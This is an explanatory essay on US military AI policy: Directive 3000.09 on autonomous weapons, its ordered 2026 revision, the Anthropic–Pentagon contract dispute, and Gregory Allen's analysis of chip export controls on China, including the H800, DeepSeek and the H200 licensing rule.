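Allen and Horowitz replied in January 2024 at the CSIS event *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*. Allen said that people could use autonomous weapons, like all weapons, for evil, but that the military could also use them lawfully. The directive therefore adds technical scrutiny, followed by approval from the department's top leaders. Horowitz agreed and stressed that every American weapon, autonomous or not, must be able to comply with the law of war. He also argued that the Pentagon has its own reasons to be careful, since commanders have no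 use for a weapon they cannot predict.

That argument is strongest when applied to malfunctions. A weapon can work as intended and still kill people it should not, if its designers chose the wrong kind of target or a commander used it in the wrong place. Horowitz relies on legal review and the commander's responsibility to prevent this, while Human Rights Watch thinks some weapons should be banned whatever the commander decides. Horowitz accepts that it is much easier to imagine an algorithm reliably recognising ships or planes than judging whether a particular person is a lawful target.

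Allen rejects "meaningful human control" as a standard because many weapons already in use would fail it. Nobody supervises an ordinary guided missile all the way to its target, let alone an unguided shell. This is a good objection to a treaty that demands constant supervision, but it has less force against a ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people, which would still allow the Phalanx and the Harpy.

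It is also unclear how hard the review is to pass. At the event Allen called the process "astonishingly senior" and Horowitz called it a huge bureaucratic lift. A year later Horowitz described the reviews as "a simple checklist" of requirements that any weapon should meet. Both descriptions could be accurate if the standards are ordinary but the signatures are hard to get. In that case the review mostly makes senior officials pay attention, and its value depends on who they are and how much time they spend on it.

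Outsiders cannot confirm that approval is hard to get, because they do not know how many weapons the signatories have approved, rejected or exempted by waiver. After the revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be subject to review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since dealt with part of the problem by enacting a provision on notification of waivers under the directive, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. However, notice of a waiver does not have to be public.

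### The revision ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but no news of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The January 2023 text is apparently still the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have issued a new one quietly.

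The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran. In a letter to Hegseth, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He added that an accident might lead the United States to lose access to foreign bases, so an enemy could have reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

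Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, two of Allen's former colleagues, want to widen the definition he explained in 2022. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that people still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the important choices are increasingly made by software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. They would treat that software as an autonomous weapon system whenever it can select and engage targets without a person.

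Their definition would still leave out software that only recommends targets. NOTUS reported that the military's use of AI came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. The directive does not require a senior review when a person approves each strike, no matter how fast the recommendations come or how little time the person has to check them. Allen is right that the policy does not require a human in the loop, but having one would not necessarily prevent this kind of mistake.

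Congress may also limit the Pentagon's discretion. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put the existing review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But it endorses autonomous weapons in general, and it relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

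### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The limits of the directive became the subject of a commercial dispute in early 2026. In January, when he issued his AI strategy, Hegseth ordered that suppliers allow the military to put their models to "any lawful use." The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

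Claude had been the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reported that the administration responded by cancelling Anthropic's federal contracts and designating the company a "supply chain risk." Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. Allen's podcast covered the escalating dispute in CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon*.

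The government's best argument is that a general in the middle of a war should not have to ask a supplier whether a mission fits its terms of service. In his June memorandum, Trump said that no company should be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that soldiers depend on, and he made the chain of command responsible for its use. He also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although he allowed waivers of up to a year. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute.

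Allen's account of the directive helps explain why Anthropic wanted the limits in its contract. US policy permits autonomous weapons after a review, which the deputy secretary can waive, so a promise not to use Claude in them would have restricted the Pentagon more than its own policy does. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive whenever it likes, but it would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

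The directive offered even less on surveillance because it covers only weapons. Trump's memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities," but that does not rule out legal surveillance that Anthropic would refuse to support.

The administration continued to use some of Anthropic's technology. In June the National Security Agency was using the company's Claude Mythos model, Freedberg reported, and the memorandum's waivers allow for that. Experts disagreed about how the memorandum would affect Anthropic's two lawsuits. Shanahan thought it came too late to sway a judge, who would have to go by the facts at the time the company sued, but he thought it could give the administration a "do-over."

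## China, military AI and controls on chips

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, not other countries' militaries. Allen had been studying China's AI plans since before he joined the JAIC. In the second half of 2018 he made four trips to China for diplomatic, military and business conferences, and met foreign ministry officials, leaders of military AI research and company executives. He published his conclusions in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Some of the people he met spoke anonymously, so readers have to rely on his account of what they said, but he also used public speeches and Chinese policy documents.

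### What Allen found in 2018

Allen concluded that Chinese leaders, including President Xi Jinping, considered leadership in AI critical to future military and economic power. Officials told him they feared an arms race, and one worried that governments would attack more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers. But most leaders thought wider military use of AI was inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. Zeng Yi, an executive at the weapons maker Norinco, predicted in a speech that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Another Chinese company, Ziyan, had already sold the United Arab Emirates a small armed drone that it advertised as capable of autonomous precision strikes.

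Chinese planners also saw AI as a chance to "leapfrog" the United States. One scholar told Allen that Washington would probably spend too much maintaining mature systems such as aircraft carriers, and too little on the new systems that threatened them. China could build cheap, long-range robotic submarines instead of matching the American fleet.

Allen gave two reasons to doubt that China's large population gives it an advantage in data. First, much training data is useful for only one purpose, so a huge collection of health records doesn't help a company build a driverless car. Second, developers can generate artificial data by simulation for some uses. Simulation takes a lot of computing power, so Allen expected competition to focus increasingly on chips.

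Chips were one of four weaknesses that Chinese experts raised with Allen, along with top talent, technical standards and software platforms. In 2018 US export restrictions had quickly brought the Chinese electronics company ZTE close to bankruptcy. Huawei could design a phone chip as advanced as Apple's, but both companies relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips. China's own factories were only just introducing the 14-nanometre generation, which Intel and Samsung had reached in 2014. Allen expected the gap to narrow over the next five years.

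Allen's advice in 2019 was cautious. He wrote that American leaders had more power over their own country's competitiveness than over China's and should set their priorities accordingly. He also noted that US restrictions had strengthened Beijing's belief in self-reliance. In 2022 he endorsed a much more ambitious attempt to hold China back.

### China's position on autonomous weapons

In April 2018 China told the United Nations that it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Allen found its definition of them "bizarrely narrow" and thought such a ban would be useless. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (May 2022), he pointed out that China wanted to ban using these weapons but not developing them. Meanwhile Chinese companies, some owned by the military, were exporting weapons they advertised as having lethal autonomous capabilities.

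Allen also revealed that, while he was at the JAIC, the Pentagon twice asked the Chinese military to discuss the risks of military AI. The Chinese side refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. China's foreign ministry continued to call for international cooperation, but it cannot speak with authority for the armed forces, which belong to the Communist Party, not the government.

This is good evidence of a gap between China's diplomacy and its military's conduct. It is weaker evidence that the diplomats and the military disagree about a ban, because Xi leads both and may be content for the diplomats to discuss a ban while the military builds weapons.

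The refusals continued after Allen left government. In December 2024 Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, said that China still explicitly refused to discuss its military modernisation, according to Defense One (2024). But CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recounts that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that year that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses only part of Allen's concern. He imagined a Chinese warning system wrongly reporting an American attack. Even under the agreement, a human who believed such a report could order a strike.

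### The four chokepoints

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration announced broad controls on chip exports to China. Allen explained them within days in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. Only one part, a ban on selling China the best AI chips, had become public in September, and critics said it would just drive Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese competitors. Allen thought they were right about the ban on its own, but the October rules also blocked the ways China could replace the chips.

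The ban on sales covered chips that could perform more than 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at more than 600 gigabytes per second. The limit on data exchange was meant to cover chips that work together in large data centres but not those in game consoles. Sellers could apply for a licence, but officials would refuse by default.

China could respond by designing its own chips. Its designers relied on software from three companies based mainly in the United States. They could use pirated or old copies, but they would still need a factory to make the chips. To limit their access to factories, the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology. Every advanced chip factory in the world depends on American machines, so TSMC would risk losing its supply of those machines if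 it made a forbidden chip for a Chinese designer.

The next alternative was to make the chips in China, so the administration restricted the machines needed for processors at 16 nm or below and for advanced memory chips. These machines also need spare parts and regular visits from the supplier's engineers, so cutting off support could harm factories that already had them. China's last option was to build its own machines, and the administration restricted American components for those too. Allen considered this the most durable American advantage.

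He described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill," but he approved of it and called it "astutely targeted."

The rules applied to all of China because checks on individual buyers had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university bought the processors through shell companies and kept building world-leading supercomputers with them. The military later set up two AI research centres there. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* says that American companies reliably obeyed the old rules but resellers still got chips to the military.

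A countrywide ban removes the need to guess which Chinese buyers are honest, but it also punishes civilian companies, and shell companies outside China remain a problem. Allen noted in 2022 that the rules did not cover Chinese-owned data centres in countries such as India. A cloud company could order 10 percent more chips than it needed at each of dozens of foreign sites and smuggle the surplus into China. He also warned that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, had far fewer resources than it needed.

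### Huawei's phone and DeepSeek's model

In 2022 Allen called the export controls a "devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate60 Pro, with a 7 nm processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The controls were meant to push SMIC back to before the 14 nm generation, but SMIC had advanced instead.

In CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Allen begins his explanation before the October rules. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 at the latest. In 2020 the first Trump administration had blocked only machines "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm or below, but factories can reuse most of their equipment, sometimes over 90 percent, from one generation of chips to the next. The rule therefore blocked little except extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns and come only from the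 Dutch company ASML, and SMIC made its 7 nm chips without them.

The October rules still allowed many machines into China if the seller did not know that the buyer would use them for advanced chips. Allen reported unproven accusations that SMIC was buying machines for 28 nm production and moving them to its 7 nm line. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers, did not bring in their own controls until July and September 2023. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

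Allen revised his view of the chip ban in March 2025, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model he considered broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. DeepSeek said it had trained R1's predecessor on Nvidia's H800, a chip that American companies could legally sell to China until October 2023.

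The H800 existed because the ban covered only chips that exceeded both limits. Officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. But Nvidia could slow the connections on its existing A100 by blowing tiny fuses after manufacture, which left its processing power intact, and it made the H800 with only minor changes to the newer H100. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes that BIS later said these weaker chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the mistake by December 2022, but fixing it took another ten months.

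Smuggling grew once the legal supply ended. Journalists at The Information found eight smuggling networks that had each completed deals worth more than $100 million. Officials told Allen that TSMC had unknowingly or carelessly made more than 2 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, for shell companies acting for Huawei. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two dies.

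Much of this account relies on anonymous sources, whose claims sometimes conflict with other reporting. Allen's sources said that only 20 percent of the AI dies SMIC produced were fully functional, while the Financial Times reported about 40 percent. At the higher rate, SMIC could make about twice as many good dies from the same amount of silicon.

People often describe all these episodes as failures of export controls, but better enforcement would have prevented only some of them.

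| What happened | Main cause | Would better enforcement have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sold H800s to China until October 2023 | The rule allowed it | No |
| SMIC bought equipment suitable for 7 nm chips | Weak rules, late allied controls and possibly false statements by buyers | Partly |
| Smugglers took H100s to China | Lack of enforcement | Largely |
| TSMC made dies for Huawei's shell companies | Poor checks on customers | Largely |
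| Huawei stockpiled advanced memory chips | News of the ban leaked four months before it took effect | No |
| DeepSeek found ways to train models with less computing power | Good research | No |

In 2025, Allen held that controls could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. He thought the United States could not expect to lead by more than a year or two, even with very aggressive rules. This is a much more modest effect than the strangling he had described in 2022.

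Allen still blamed poor implementation for much of the trouble. But BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police American exports of sensitive technology worldwide, and he had predicted in 2022 that this would be a problem. If Congress is unlikely to pay for proper enforcement, leaks are a foreseeable result of the policy and should count against it.

### The H200 rule

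In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H800. Six days before the announcement, Allen had told senators in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that computing power was America's largest advantage over China in AI. Without the Biden controls, he said, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China.

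On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials would consider applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

Under the new rule, an exporter may sell China at most half as many chips of a given model as it has sold in the United States. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, US customers bought a little under two million H200s and comparable AMD chips in 2025, which would let China buy about 890,000. Allen's sources said that about three-quarters of Huawei's 910Cs survived assembly, and that each had roughly 60 percent of an H100's performance when running a finished model. On those figures, all of Huawei's TSMC dies together would match about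 450,000 H100s. The rule would let China buy about twice that many chips, each better than an H100.

The government also takes a share of the money. The day after the rule came out, Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on the chips, which amounts to an export fee, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). The chips are made abroad, and the new licences cover only exports from the United States. Nvidia must therefore import the chips and pay the tariff before sending them to China, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

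Exporters certify their own compliance with the cap. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* described the policy as tough guidelines with weak enforcement. Allen had warned against almost the same combination in 2025, because it has most of the drawbacks of strict controls without the strategic benefits.

But China did not want its companies to buy the chips freely. That month, customs officials told shipping agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Nvidia received licences for limited quantities but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term.

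Beijing's refusal of the chips counts against the argument that selling them keeps China dependent on American technology. It also fits Allen's prediction that no change in US policy would persuade China to stop seeking independence. But opponents of controls can also explain the refusal, because after years of American bans, Chinese officials have good reason not to let the country's AI industry depend on a supply that Washington could cut off again.

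### The case against controls

The first argument against the controls is financial. Designing a chip costs billions of dollars and making one more copy costs very little, so each sale in China helps pay for the next design. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) argues that under the controls American companies lose these profits and the customer feedback that improves their products.

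Allen replies that the sales mostly went elsewhere. Nvidia could not make enough AI chips to meet demand after 2022, so any chip it did not sell to China had another buyer. He found in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that the three largest American suppliers of chipmaking machines increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. This is a good answer for those years, but it may not last, because Allen thinks Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls, and Nvidia's shortage will presumably end.

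The same paper identifies a drawback that opponents of the controls could cite. Early controls often covered only goods shipped from American soil, so suppliers moved production abroad. The three companies' sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of US exports of such equipment to China in 2016, and 3.1 times in 2024.

A more serious objection is that controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. The Cipher Brief says in *Export Controls Backfire* that the controls "supercharged" China's drive for self-sufficiency, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes an all-out Chinese effort in response. If Chinese developers learn to use Huawei's chips and software, the United States will lose customers and the power to threaten them.

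Allen accepts that controls made China want independence more, but he denies that this necessarily brought independence sooner. China had set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking machines in 2015, three years before the restrictions on ZTE. It also came to dominate solar panels, though the United States had not controlled the equipment used to make them. In 2023 Chinese companies supplied only about 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking machines bought in China, mostly for older kinds of chip.

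One of Allen's own examples supports the other side. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, the memory chip maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain because it feared future controls. Allen is probably right that China would have pursued independence anyway, but he cannot show how fast it would have moved if companies like YMTC had still trusted their American suppliers.

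He also asks critics to imagine selling China nuclear submarines. The revenue would help American shipyards, but China would copy the submarines and continue to build its own. The comparison works fairly well for chipmaking machines, which China has tried hard to copy. It works less well for AI chips, because Huawei already designs good ones and mainly struggles to manufacture them. Taking apart an H200 would not solve that problem. The better argument against selling H200s is that China could use them.

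Opponents of the controls have good evidence that chips are still being smuggled into China. Allen's DeepSeek paper for CSIS cites press reports that smugglers were already moving Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, and that some had copied the serial numbers of servers sent to China onto other machines to fool inspectors. The controls still have value, because smuggled chips cost more and come without normal support. An expert interviewed by The Cipher Brief considered the controls effective for this reason, even with the current level of smuggling.

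Some of the best evidence that the chip controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips," and that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Liang had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, although he might have exaggerated the harm if he wanted the bans lifted.

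### How far behind China is

In March 2025 Allen expected the chip controls to have their greatest effect in the following years, as American companies moved to better chips and China stayed at 7 nm. The controls had not opened a wide gap in model quality by then. By his comparison, DeepSeek's R1 was only about half a year behind the best American models.

Chinese developers can keep up partly through distillation, a form of copying in which they train a model on the answers of a better one. Allen thought there was strong evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Chip controls cannot prevent distillation. He concluded that a lasting advantage would have to come from the data centres that run the models, because secrets are hard to keep.

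On that view, a small gap in quality is weak evidence of whether the controls work. A country with fewer chips can have an excellent model but be unable to offer it to as many people or run as many copies. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users soon after R1 made it famous. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had probably run out of computing power.
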